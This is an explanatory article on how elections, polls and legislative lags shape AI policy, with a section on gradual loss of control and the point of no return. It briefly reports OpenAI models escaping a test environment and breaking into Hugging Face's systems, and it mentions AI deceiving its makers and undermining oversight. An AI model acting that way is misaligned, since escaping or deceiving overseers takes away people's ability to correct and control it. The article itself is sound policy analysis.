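# Elections and public opinion as slow levers over AI development and deployment

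## Why are elections and public opinion called slow levers over AI?

Elections and public opinion are two ways people outside the AI industry can influence how companies build AI systems and how businesses and governments use them. They seldom act on a developer directly. Voters choose officials, officials pass laws and issue orders, and the laws and orders bind developers. These levers are called slow because years can pass between a change in what the public wants and a change in what a company has to do. The delay matters more if some mistakes with AI can't be repaired later, as some researchers suspect. They expect people to lose control over AI gradually, and they think that beyond some stage nobody could regain it.

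A lever is any way people can change what AI developers and deployers do (a deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use). Writers on AI policy mostly use the word for government tools. GovAI's *AI Policy Levers*, a review of what the US government could do about AI on national security grounds, covers federal research spending, which it ranks as the tool most likely to be used, along with others such as export controls, antitrust enforcement and the "born secret" doctrine, which treats certain information as classified from the moment it exists. Voters can't use these tools themselves, but they have some influence over the people who can.

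Other levers work in days or weeks. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, chose not to release its new GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). It didn't need anyone's vote to do so. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy almost at once. But whoever controls a fast lever can also stop using it. Anthropic, another leading developer, had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

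### Four routes from opinion to policy

*Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson, 2013; first published in 1995) describes two ways public opinion affects American policy in general. The first is electoral turnover, in which an election changes who holds office and the newcomers make different policy. Officials already in office can also work out what today's opinion will mean for them at the next election and change policy beforehand, which Stimson and colleagues called rational anticipation, also known as policy accommodation.

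People can also vote directly on policy. About half of US states let citizens put a proposed law on the ballot by collecting signatures, though the federal government has no such procedure. People can also pressure local officials over permits. Companies train and run large AI models in data centres, which need land, a lot of electricity and often water, so a county board can block a data centre by refusing to rezone the land. That decision may take only weeks, but it doesn't change any existing model, and the company can apply in another county.

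Voters have to wait for an election to replace officeholders. Citizens' ballot proposals usually have to wait too, since most states that allow them hold the vote only at a general election. The timing of elections varies considerably between democracies.

| Office or chamber | Length of term | Next regular election |
|---|---|---|
| US House of Representatives | 2 years | November 2028 |
| US president | 4 years | November 2028 |
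| US Senate | 6 years, with about a third of seats up every 2 years | November 2028 |
| European Parliament | 5 years | 2029 |
| UK House of Commons | up to 5 years | by August 2029 |
| Australian House of Representatives | up to 3 years | by 2028 |

An American who changes her mind about AI the week after the November 2026 midterms must wait two years to vote on her representative again, and the winners of that election will take their seats in January 2029. British and Australian prime ministers can call early elections, but voters cannot force them to. In the EU, electing a very different Parliament would not be enough to change the law, because the European Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing laws and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, normally has to approve them too. Those governments hold elections at different times.

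Accommodation can be much quicker, since a legislator who is afraid of losing her seat can switch sides on a bill tomorrow. Whether she is afraid depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or judge politicians, as distinct from which side they take. Even if 80 percent of the public favours a rule for AI companies, a legislator can safely ignore them if hardly any would base their vote on it. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien compared opinion polls with government budgets across nineteen policy domains in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and found that governments responded to changes in opinion. The degree of response varied with the salience of the domain and with how a country divides power among its institutions. None of this evidence is about AI, so expecting the same of AI policy is an inference, and perhaps an optimistic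 one, because governments set budgets every year but have no such regular schedule for AI laws.

Fear of voters also competes with other pressures on legislators. According to *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want*, a contribution to a 2026 debate among political scientists, responsive representatives must perceive the public's preferences correctly, have incentives to act on them that outweigh their other incentives, and be able to carry them out. Campaign money is one of those other incentives. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates, but may not give money to candidates or parties or coordinate its spending with them. Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces these committees to the Supreme Court's January 2010 *Citizens United* decision and a later case,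 *SpeechNow*. A super PAC with a large budget can make a legislator weighing an AI bill fear the industry's displeasure as much as the public's, or more where the public is not paying much attention.

### Where the time goes

The lag is the time between a change in public opinion and a change in what AI developers must do. An event usually prompts the change in opinion, so it helps to start one step earlier, with the event.

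People cannot react to an event they never hear about. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped a closed environment while the company was testing their hacking skills, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. The public knows this because OpenAI disclosed it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that OpenAI also told the European regulator, and contrasts this with recent assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such cases. The leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The public therefore bases its opinion of AI partly on older models.

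The main obstacle between public opinion and the political agenda is competition from other issues. A legislature can deal with only so many subjects in a session, so AI has to displace another one, such as a war or the price of housing. A steady majority in the polls does not achieve that by itself. AI moves up the agenda when voters see it as a pressing issue, and their concern can fade while a committee is still scheduling hearings.

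Putting AI on the legislative agenda is easier than passing a law. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, or about one in eight, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). This share is a poor measure of how often the public gets its way, since many bills duplicate one another and their subjects range from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. In Congress, a bill must pass both chambers, usually with sixty votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president can still veto it.

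When states act first, the federal government can still stop them through preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides or forbids the laws of a lower one. It can also use funding to pressure them. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called on federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit the funds if those rules might hinder the funding's effectiveness. The state's law stays in force, so this is not preemption, but the legislature may well hesitate to pass another.

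A law may not bind anyone for some time after it is signed, because legislatures give companies time to prepare, agencies have to write the detailed rules, and opponents can ask a court to suspend it. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission's power to fine the makers of those models began only in August 2026. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led the drafters to add rules for a kind of system that the original proposal had barely considered.

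Enforcement, finally, depends on officials who want to enforce the law and know enough to do it, so it can weaken even when the law doesn't change. The same *AI Action Plan* ordered a review of all investigations begun under the previous administration by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to make sure that none rested on theories of liability that would unduly burden AI. An election had quickly changed enforcement. New officials can loosen rules as well as tighten them, and loosening is often faster because an agency can drop a case without asking Congress.

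These steps can overlap. A legislator who already has a finished draft saves a year when the right event comes along, and companies sometimes comply with a law before they have to. Still, AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this mismatch among the main difficulties for policymakers. As a result, even a law that arrives on time can fail to cover what it was meant to. For example, some current rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computing power when the model is answering, which a training threshold does not capture.

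### Gradual loss of control and the point of no return

Democracies mostly live with slow policy. Governments took decades to remove lead from petrol, and the delay did terrible harm to people's health, but they were still able to remove it. The worry about AI is that democracies could lose the ability to correct course.

In a gradual loss of control, people lose influence over AI and their own institutions step by step, without a single decisive event. Most people instead picture a sudden takeover, in which one or more AI systems quickly overpower human institutions, perhaps after deceiving their makers for a time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. For example, a firm lets an AI system run its purchasing because its competitors have done so. Later, there is too much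 going on for any manager to follow, and the firm needs more AI to keep up with the AI it has. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system seeking power, because economies and states have served people's interests partly out of a need for people's work.

Definitions of loss of control differ on whether they include heavy reliance on AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control lapses, and its chapter on the subject deals with the active kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for both, provided there is "no clear path to regaining control". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues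 that dependence on AI, or a temporary handover of decisions, is permanent disempowerment only if no realistic means of restoring human influence remain. A country whose hospitals and tax office would stop without AI is dependent on it, but has not lost control if its parliament can still order changes to those systems and see them carried out.

A takeover that happens within weeks leaves no time for an election, so the public could only have influenced it beforehand. A gradual loss of control might span several electoral cycles, and each election would be a chance to change direction. But it would also give fewer warnings, and people may keep voting while their votes have less and less effect.

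The point of no return is the stage after which people can no longer reverse a loss of control. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that this is the date to worry about, and that it could come years before an AI system visibly runs anything. In two of his examples, democratic control fails first. In one, AI systems are still weak and narrow, but they earn so much money that political opposition to slowing them down has become too strong to beat. In the other, AI-driven persuasion has left the public too divided and tribal to take the risk seriously.

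Whether it is too late to act also depends on how long the available lever takes to work. If the point of no return comes at time *T* and a lever takes time *L* to work, the last useful moment to start using it is *T* − *L*. A company that can switch off a model the same day has until almost *T*. But if a change in public opinion takes six years to become an enforced law, opinion has to change six years before *T*, when the danger will probably look smaller and the evidence weaker.

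Nobody knows when the point of no return will arrive, and some experts think catastrophic loss of control will never happen. Even so, delay raises the risk of acting too late. Suppose, for illustration, that the point of no return has a 5% chance of arriving each year. A correction that takes two years would then have about a 90% chance (0.95²) of coming in time, while one that takes eight years would have about a 66% chance. A late correction to an ordinary harm is still worth having, but one that comes after the point of no return is worth nothing.

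Elections and public opinion have to be both strong enough to change what the developers of the most capable AI systems do, despite their money and the pace of their rivals, and quick enough to do so while people can still make the change last. A county board that blocks a data centre in a month acts quickly but may change very little about AI, while a thorough federal statute might change a great deal but come too late.

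## What does the public want from AI policy, and does it vote on it?

Opinion polls can measure which side people take on an issue, how much it matters to them, and whether it would change their vote. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to keep it under human control, but in 2026 very few named it as the subject they most wanted candidates to discuss. It is much less clear how many would abandon a candidate over it.

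### Which side people take

A late September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the country and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

About eight in ten of the same people said it was extremely or very important for government policy to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting American workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, President Trump's main reason for not slowing down. Adults under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI development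 than those over 60. Young Americans vote less often, especially in midterms, so voters are probably a little less worried than the public as a whole.

Other polls also find majority support for regulation. Nearly two-thirds of voters want the government to regulate AI, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published in September 2026. In a more demanding survey from spring 2025, Gallup made respondents choose between rules for AI safety and data security, with slower development, and the fastest possible development, with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

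Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025 and found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The median across the countries was 34%, and the figure in South Korea was 16%. People can also want AI regulated without dreading it. In a UK survey of about 3,500 people in late 2024, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

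### What people object to

People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about their jobs, their electricity bills, their children's schooling or the end of human control. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up the film *Terminator*. A science teacher in Utah, who uses AI to prepare her lessons, wanted protection for children and for privacy. In a 2024 Pew survey, about two-thirds of US adults were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

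Poll results are most lopsided on data centres. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a September survey of 1,000 people, only 11% of Americans would support one in their own community and 65% would oppose it, with nearly half of all respondents strongly opposed. Opponents cited the environment, land use and local disruption, utility bills, and distrust of AI and the companies behind it. Garekar's *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (2026) also links anger over data centres to rising utility costs and fears about jobs.

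Most of these objections have little to do with losing control of AI. A legislature could address most of them by making data centres pay for their own power lines, keeping them away from homes and limiting their water use, without changing how companies train or test their models. Distrust of AI is the exception, since these measures would not reduce it.

Many supporters of Trump's MAGA movement apparently want AI development to continue but don't want a data centre near their homes. In a CNBC poll from October 2026, nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one.

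The public still cares about control, which came out level with jobs in the AP-NORC poll. But "keep AI under human control" is what political scientists call a valence issue, one on which nearly everybody wants the same outcome but people disagree about how to get it. A senator can therefore agree with eight in ten voters and still oppose every bill that would require a company to test a model before releasing it. Officials can't do the same with a proposed data centre, because the county either approves it or doesn't. A majority against data centres thus gives officials clearer instructions than a majority for human control, which leaves them free to decide what control requires.

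### How much AI matters to voters

Pollsters measure salience in several ways, and the choice of method strongly affects the results. In July 2026 Pew asked 3,554 adults which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Half of them were given no suggested answers, and 2% of that half named technology or AI (Pew Research Center, 2026). That category tied with crime and social issues for eighth place among the topics named, while 27% named the economy and another 27% gave no answer or weren't sure.

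Other issues show why it would be wrong to conclude that 98% of Americans don't care about AI. Pew gave the other half of the sample a list to choose from. In October it asked instead whether each of several issues was very important to people's vote, and *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reported the answers of 3,917 registered voters.

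| Issue | Named without prompting, July | Chosen from a list, July | "Very important" to vote, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 27% | 47% | 84% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% | 59% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% | 68% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% | 57% |
| Education | 1% | 5% | 62% |

The July figures cover all adults and the October figures only registered voters, but that difference doesn't explain gaps this large. Only 1% of people mentioned education in July, half as many as mentioned technology or AI, yet 62% of voters called education very important in October. The open question in July records what people think of first, while the October question lets them rate every issue as important. Neither question measures how voters weigh AI against other concerns, such as the price of petrol.

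Still, every available measure puts AI well behind the leading issues. The July list did not include AI, and hardly anyone added it under "other". Kiley and colleagues' summary of the issues most voters considered important in October runs from the economy down to foreign policy and does not include AI. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest in Gallup's survey at the end of that month. The economy and living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey, as EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported the day before the vote.

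Senior congressional staff had reached the same view months earlier. In April, Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms for its survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Only 6% picked AI or data centres, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living. Whether officials accommodate public opinion depends on what they think voters will punish, and few of these staff expected AI to be among voters' main concerns.

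### Would it change anyone's vote?

In a September 2026 poll of registered voters, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). But that preference may not change how they vote. A Republican who wants her candidate to be tougher on AI companies can tell a pollster so and still vote for him because the alternative is a Democrat.

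Most voters stay with their party. Kiley and colleagues found that 87% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were backing a Democrat for the House, and 77% of Trump's voters were backing a Republican. Trump himself was a factor in the vote for 63% of registered voters. As an issue, AI can therefore mainly sway people with weak party ties and people who might otherwise stay at home.

Voters would also need to know which party to reward, and on AI they mostly don't. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The next highest of the twelve issues was the budget deficit, at 33% (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). A September poll by The New York Times and Siena University gave Republicans a slight lead on AI, within the margin of error. It was the only issue on which they led (Rothschild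 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac poll had Democrats 13 points ahead on AI.

| Poll | When (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, from Daniller and colleagues | July 6–12 | 22% | 23% | 51% |
| Times/Siena, from Rothschild | Published September 15 | 40% | 42% | – |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | September 24–28 | 23% | 21% | 39% |
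| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 29 | 42% | 29% | 13% |

The wording explains some of this. Pew asked which party people agree with and offered "neither" as an answer, which half chose. Quinnipiac asked which party would do a better job, and the 13% who saw no difference had to volunteer that answer. Wording can't easily explain why Times/Siena and Quinnipiac differ by 15 points on the margin between the parties. Perhaps opinion moved in those two weeks, when AI was constantly in the news, but many voters may have no firm view of where the parties stand. That would be reasonable because, as Rothschild noted, Democrats had no common position and some Republicans were more cautious than the president.

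Ortutay and Sanders reported that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten on each side trusted neither party. This especially weakens electoral turnover as a lever over AI, because if voters throw out one party over AI without knowing what the other would do, the winners can do more or less as they like.

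An issue can matter in a close race even if it isn't among voters' top priorities. Suppose 2% of voters in a district would decide on AI alone, and three-quarters of them favour the candidate with the stricter position. That candidate gets 1.5% of the vote from this group and her opponent gets 0.5%, a net advantage of one percentage point. (The 2% is illustrative, since voters who want to hear candidates discuss AI won't necessarily vote on it.) One point decides few House races, but those few can determine which party controls the House.

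Data centres look like a bigger electoral risk for politicians than AI in general. Kiley and colleagues asked voters how they felt about elected officials who support building data centres in their area, and 61% disliked them for it while 8% liked them. Among Republicans, the split was 44% to 14%. These answers still don't show that votes changed, but they concern a politician's conduct, and voters can easily find out whether their county commissioner backed a project.

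### How settled are these opinions?

People will answer survey questions about things they have never thought about. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion, although no such act existed. Philip Converse had found something similar with real issues in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). When interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions every two years, many switched sides and then switched back, apparently at random. He concluded that much of the public had no real opinion on those questions and was choosing an answer to be polite or to end the interview.

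This research predates AI policy, so applying it here is an inference, but some evidence suggests it fits. In the Quinnipiac poll, 16% had no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with between 4% and 6% on the six other issues. Wording also affects answers most when the rules are unfamiliar. "Guardrails" sounds prudent, and a pollster who asked about "new federal restrictions on American software companies" would probably get a smaller majority for much the same law. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing, and few polls mention that a rule might raise prices, delay a medical tool or help a Chinese competitor. Opponents will mention all of these as soon as there is a bill.

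Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, however, argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that random answers largely cancel out across a large sample, leaving a collective opinion that is fairly stable and sensible. If Americans were answering at random about AI, roughly as many would say it is moving too slowly as too fast, but "too fast" leads by eight to one. The 80% in Gallup's 2025 survey supported safety rules even if they slowed development. Errors don't cancel out when a loaded word pushes everyone the same way, so the size of any one majority deserves some suspicion. But the direction of opinion has held up across pollsters who asked quite different questions, and careful wording is unlikely to reverse it.

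### Is AI still a low-salience issue?

Worry about AI rose sharply in 2023 and then levelled off. Pew found 38% of Americans more concerned than excited about it in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 52% in August 2023 and 50% in June 2025. A large majority of voters already wanted to slow AI down in 2023, when few candidates were talking about it. In a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, 72% wanted slower development and 8% faster. AP-NORC asked a different question, so its 64% in 2026 doesn't show that support has fallen.

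Since then, more people have found something specific to be angry about. Concern about AI's effect on the environment grew over the year to September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). In UMass Poll's surveys, the share of Americans who think Trump has handled AI poorly rose seven points between March and September, to 57%. The strength of feeling about data centres matters too, because people who strongly oppose something are more likely to turn up at a meeting or remember a vote than people who lean against it. These views have hardened, and it would be a mistake to treat them like poll answers about a hypothetical act of Congress.

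An issue's salience can also change much faster than people's positions on it. The share of Americans naming an economic problem as the "most important problem facing this country today" fell from 36% in June 2026 to 28% in July (Gallup, 2026). The share naming AI could rise by as much in a month after a bad enough event, though it could fall again just as quickly.

In late 2026, AI is still a low-salience issue in national voting, but data centres no longer are, at least where a company wants to build one. A member of Congress who votes against safety tests for new models can expect most of her constituents to disagree with her but very few to vote against her over it in November. A county commissioner who votes for a data centre has more reason to worry about losing votes.

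## How long does policy take to follow public opinion?

In most cases political scientists have measured, policy takes years to follow public opinion, and on many issues it never catches up. Nobody has measured the speed for AI, which is too new to have decades of matching polls and laws. Any estimate has to draw on older subjects, such as public spending, healthcare and immigration, and on the dates of the few AI laws that have passed.

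### The thermostatic model

Christopher Wlezien proposed the thermostatic model in a 1995 article, *The Public as Thermostat*, and later developed it with Stuart Soroka. They compare the public to a thermostat and policymakers to a furnace. When the room is colder than the setting, the thermostat signals for heat, and the signal weakens as the furnace warms the room.

The signal is the relative preference, the gap between the amount of a policy the public wants and the amount it has. Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, write it as

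*R* = *P\** − *P*

where *P\** is the wanted level of policy, *P* is the actual level and *R* is the relative preference. If *R* is positive the public wants more of the policy, and if it is negative the public wants less.

Polls mostly measure *R*. Respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, say whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on welfare, schools and other areas. Most people can answer that, though few could say how many billions they would like the government to spend on schools. Pollsters almost never ask about *P\**, so researchers have to estimate it from indicators such as consumer confidence or unemployment.

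The AP-NORC question about whether AI is developing too fast has a similar form, although it concerns the technology and not the amount of regulation. Suppose the 64% who said "too fast" in September 2026 fell to 40% by 2029. This could happen because the government had slowed AI down enough to satisfy people, so *P* had risen, or because people had got used to the pace, so *P\** had fallen. The poll result would be the same in both cases, so a politician could easily conclude that the public had lost interest when the policy had actually worked.

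The model also needs a rule for the government. In the simplest version, policy changes each year in proportion to the previous year's relative preference:

*P*(this year) − *P*(last year) = *k* × *R*(last year)

Here *k* is the share of the gap that the government closes in a year. A government with a *k* of 1 delivers everything the public wanted one year late, while one with a *k* of 0 ignores the public.

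### Why a responsive government can stay behind

Suppose the public wants ten more units of AI regulation than it has, and the government closes 20% of the gap each year. These numbers are invented, and there is no good unit for regulation. If the public's wishes stay the same, the gap shrinks to 8 units after one year, 6.4 after two, and about 5 after three. If the wanted level also rises by one unit a year, because AI systems keep doing new things that people want rules for, the gap shrinks more slowly and then stops shrinking.

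| Years | Gap if the wanted level stays fixed | Gap if the wanted level rises by 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

The gap settles at five units because the government then adds 20% of five, or one unit of regulation, each year, and the public wants one more unit each year. A country that started with no gap would also settle at five. In general, the gap settles at *g*/*k*, where *g* is the yearly rise in the level the public wants.

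In this example the government responds every year, and policy eventually rises as fast as the public's demands. A researcher comparing the two trends would find policy highly responsive, yet the policy in force is always the one people wanted five years earlier. If the level people wanted rose by three units a year instead of one, policy would still be five years behind, but the gap would be fifteen units.

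The result is worse if demand accelerates. If the amount of regulation the public wanted doubled every year, the gap would keep growing, and the government would end up supplying about a sixth of what the public wanted at any time. That case is extreme, since demand for rules need not grow as fast as the technology. Someone who in 2023 wanted companies to test their models before release may want the same in 2026.

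But the gap can also grow while the public's wishes stay the same, because existing rules, such as those based on training computation, can become less effective as the technology changes. In the arithmetic, losing one unit of effective regulation a year has the same effect as the public wanting one more unit each year. Legislators can therefore reduce the gap by acting faster, which raises *k*, or by writing rules that stay effective longer, which lowers *g*. The EU's AI Act attempts the second by letting the European Commission change the computing threshold for the most capable models without a new law.

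Real legislatures change policy less smoothly than this. They may do nothing for six years and then pass a large law in a month, so a *k* of 20% can at best describe a long-run average.

### Do governments respond between elections?

British evidence supports the model's account of how the public responds to policy. An annual index tracked left-right opinion from 1945 to 2015, using 287 poll questions about subjects such as taxes, public spending, trade unions and inequality. The public moved right when the government spent and taxed more, and left when it did less. When a disturbance pushed opinion away from its expected level, about 80% of the gap closed within a year.

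That 80% describes how fast the public reacted. The government's response to opinion was roughly zero. Non-military spending was not significantly affected by the previous year's opinion, opinion over the previous four years, or a forecast of the next year's opinion. It depended instead on which party held office. Labour governments raised this spending by between 0.5% and 0.7% of GDP a year more than Conservative ones did, after allowing for unemployment and inflation.

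There is no sign that officeholders adapted the overall size of the British state to public opinion between elections, which is called policy accommodation. Opinion could change it only through electoral turnover, which can take a very long time. The public began moving left in 1979, the year the Conservatives took office, and reached its leftmost point of that period in the early 1990s, but the Conservatives governed until 1997. Opinion was about as far left in 1992, when they won again, as in 1997, when Labour won by a landslide. Judgements of competence affected voting intentions more than left-right preferences did, so a public that wanted a different policy could be stuck with the old one until it trusted the opposition to run the country.

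Soroka and Wlezien had found that governments did respond to opinion in Britain, the United States and Canada. The disagreement comes largely from what each side measured. Soroka and Wlezien compared opinion on particular areas, such as health or defence, with the budget for each. The British index combines many economic questions, and the spending figure covers everything except defence. Both findings would be right if a government moved money from transport to hospitals because voters wanted it to, but kept the total where its own party wanted it.

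Some of the public's response to policy in particular areas may also be an illusion. People who say the government should spend more on health may partly be expressing a general feeling about the size of the state. Van Hauwaert and colleagues found something like this in American survey answers about education, the environment, health and welfare between 1973 and 2019. Preferences in the four areas rose and fell together, partly because people were reacting to total social spending, and there was no general pattern of people reacting to each area's own budget.

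The measured delay also depends on what researchers count as policy. When British opinion moved left, governments put more left-wing themes into their budget speeches but didn't change taxes or spending to match. Politicians could likewise respond to worried voters by giving speeches about AI safety, and a researcher who counted speeches as policy would conclude that the government had responded, even if no laws had changed.

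The results for particular areas are probably the better guide to AI, since a government can change a rule for AI developers without giving up its general programme. But governments probably respond less to public opinion on AI because few voters treat it as a priority. The British result suggests that a government with a secure majority and a strong view of its own on AI may well keep its policy until voters remove it.

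### The American states

US states make a better test because there are fifty of them and they pass laws on everything from taxes to abortion. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2017) compared public opinion with state policy from 1936 to 2014. The study used about 1.5 million individual answers to questions on more than 300 issues, according to MIT News' *People power*. Where the public was more liberal, policy later moved in a liberal direction on both economic and social issues.

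Policy moved gradually, and large changes were the sum of small responses over many years. Turnover between parties accounted for only a fraction of the movement, and much of it came from officials who stayed in office and adapted. This is the reverse of the British finding. The difference may be institutional, since British parties enforce strict discipline on their members of parliament, while American legislators have more freedom to break with their party.

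If the state results hold for AI, voters may not need to vote anyone out of office to get new rules. But Caughey and Warshaw found that policy responded more strongly to public opinion on social issues, such as gay rights and abortion, than on economic ones, which included labour law and environmental regulation. Rules for AI companies would probably belong with the economic issues, on which states have less freedom to make their own policy.

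A state's policy can also move toward what the public wants for years (responsiveness) without matching what the majority wants (congruence). *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated support for 39 policies in each state, in areas including health care, education and law enforcement. Policy responded strongly to opinion but matched the majority only about half the time, which is the rate expected if each yes-or-no policy were decided at random.

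Medical marijuana laws show that public opinion can influence policy even when many states go against the majority. Hare and Monogan found in *The democratic deficit on salient issues* that medical marijuana had majority support in all 50 states in 2014. A larger majority helped, since 16 of the 18 states where it was most popular allowed it, but 27 states still banned it.

Lax and Phillips found that an issue's salience was one of the largest influences on whether policy matched opinion, along with term limits and how professional the legislature was. Hare and Monogan tested whether the match also improves when an issue becomes more salient, using seven of the policies Lax and Phillips had studied. These policies, on immigration and health, had received more attention in the news by 2014 than in 2008. Policy matched majority opinion 42% of the time in 2008 and 52% in 2014. With only two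 points in time and no comparison group of neglected issues, they could not show that the extra attention caused the improvement.

Even if it did, ten percentage points in six years is slow. The share of mismatches fell from 58% to 48%, or by about 3% a year. At that rate, it would take more than twenty years to halve the mismatches. (This is not a measure of *k*, because it counts how many policies were on the wrong side of the majority, not how far away they were, and opinion on some of the seven moved in the meantime.)

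Individual legislators match majority opinion somewhat more often than the laws they pass do. Matsusaka (2025) found that state legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time. He measured majority opinion from referendum results rather than polls, using laws that citizens had forced onto the ballot for voters to keep or reject. An earlier draft, Matsusaka (2024), reports a sample of 32 laws in nine states and 4,094 votes by legislators. Each law had drawn enough opposition for people to collect signatures against it, so the rate may be higher or lower on less contentious subjects.

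Laws could match public opinion less closely than legislators do, partly because an old law stays in force until somebody replaces it. A majority that wants no change gets its way when the legislature does nothing, but supporters of AI rules usually need a new law, which takes a bill, a hearing and a governor's signature. They have large majorities, and Hare and Monogan found that states were more likely to change a policy to match opinion when the majority was lopsided. Their main disadvantage is that the issue has low salience among voters.

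### What kind of issue is AI?

Most people don't follow policy closely, but Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues suggest in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that they can still react against policy changes, as the thermostatic model predicts. Americans know which party holds the White House, and they know that Democrats generally want the government to do more and Republicans want it to do less, so they can guess which way policy is moving. For example, the requirement that people buy health insurance came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, but the public took it for a liberal policy when Barack Obama put it in his health law.

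This shortcut works only on issues where the parties regularly take opposing sides. The parties mostly agree on NASA funding, for example, so people can't infer from a change of president what will happen to it, and opinion doesn't react. Atkinson and colleagues also describe a group of issues, including gay rights and women's equality, on which opinion moves in one direction for decades, partly because younger generations replace older ones. This long cultural shift overwhelms any reaction to the party in power.

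So far, AI has looked more like an issue on which the parties don't regularly divide. Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, under Joe Biden, and 50% were in June 2025, under Donald Trump, who had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office. If people had been inferring AI policy from the president's party, concern should have grown. This evidence is only suggestive, because Pew asked about feelings towards AI and not about regulation. A year later, half of Americans still agreed with neither party on AI.

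That may be changing. By September 2026, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast, and most Americans thought Trump had handled AI poorly. If Democrats settle on stricter rules and Republicans on fewer, voters will have an easy way to tell which direction policy is moving, and they should be better able to adjust their demands in response.

If AI became a partisan issue, the rules would not necessarily get stricter in the long run. According to Atkinson and colleagues, opinion on partisan issues moves up and down around much the same average and is roughly where it started after fifty years. Support for AI regulation would rise under Republican presidents and fall under Democratic ones, and the rules might tighten and loosen with it. A company that dislikes a rule could then reasonably hope to outlast it. Congress would also find it harder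 to pass AI legislation if the parties voted on it as blocs.

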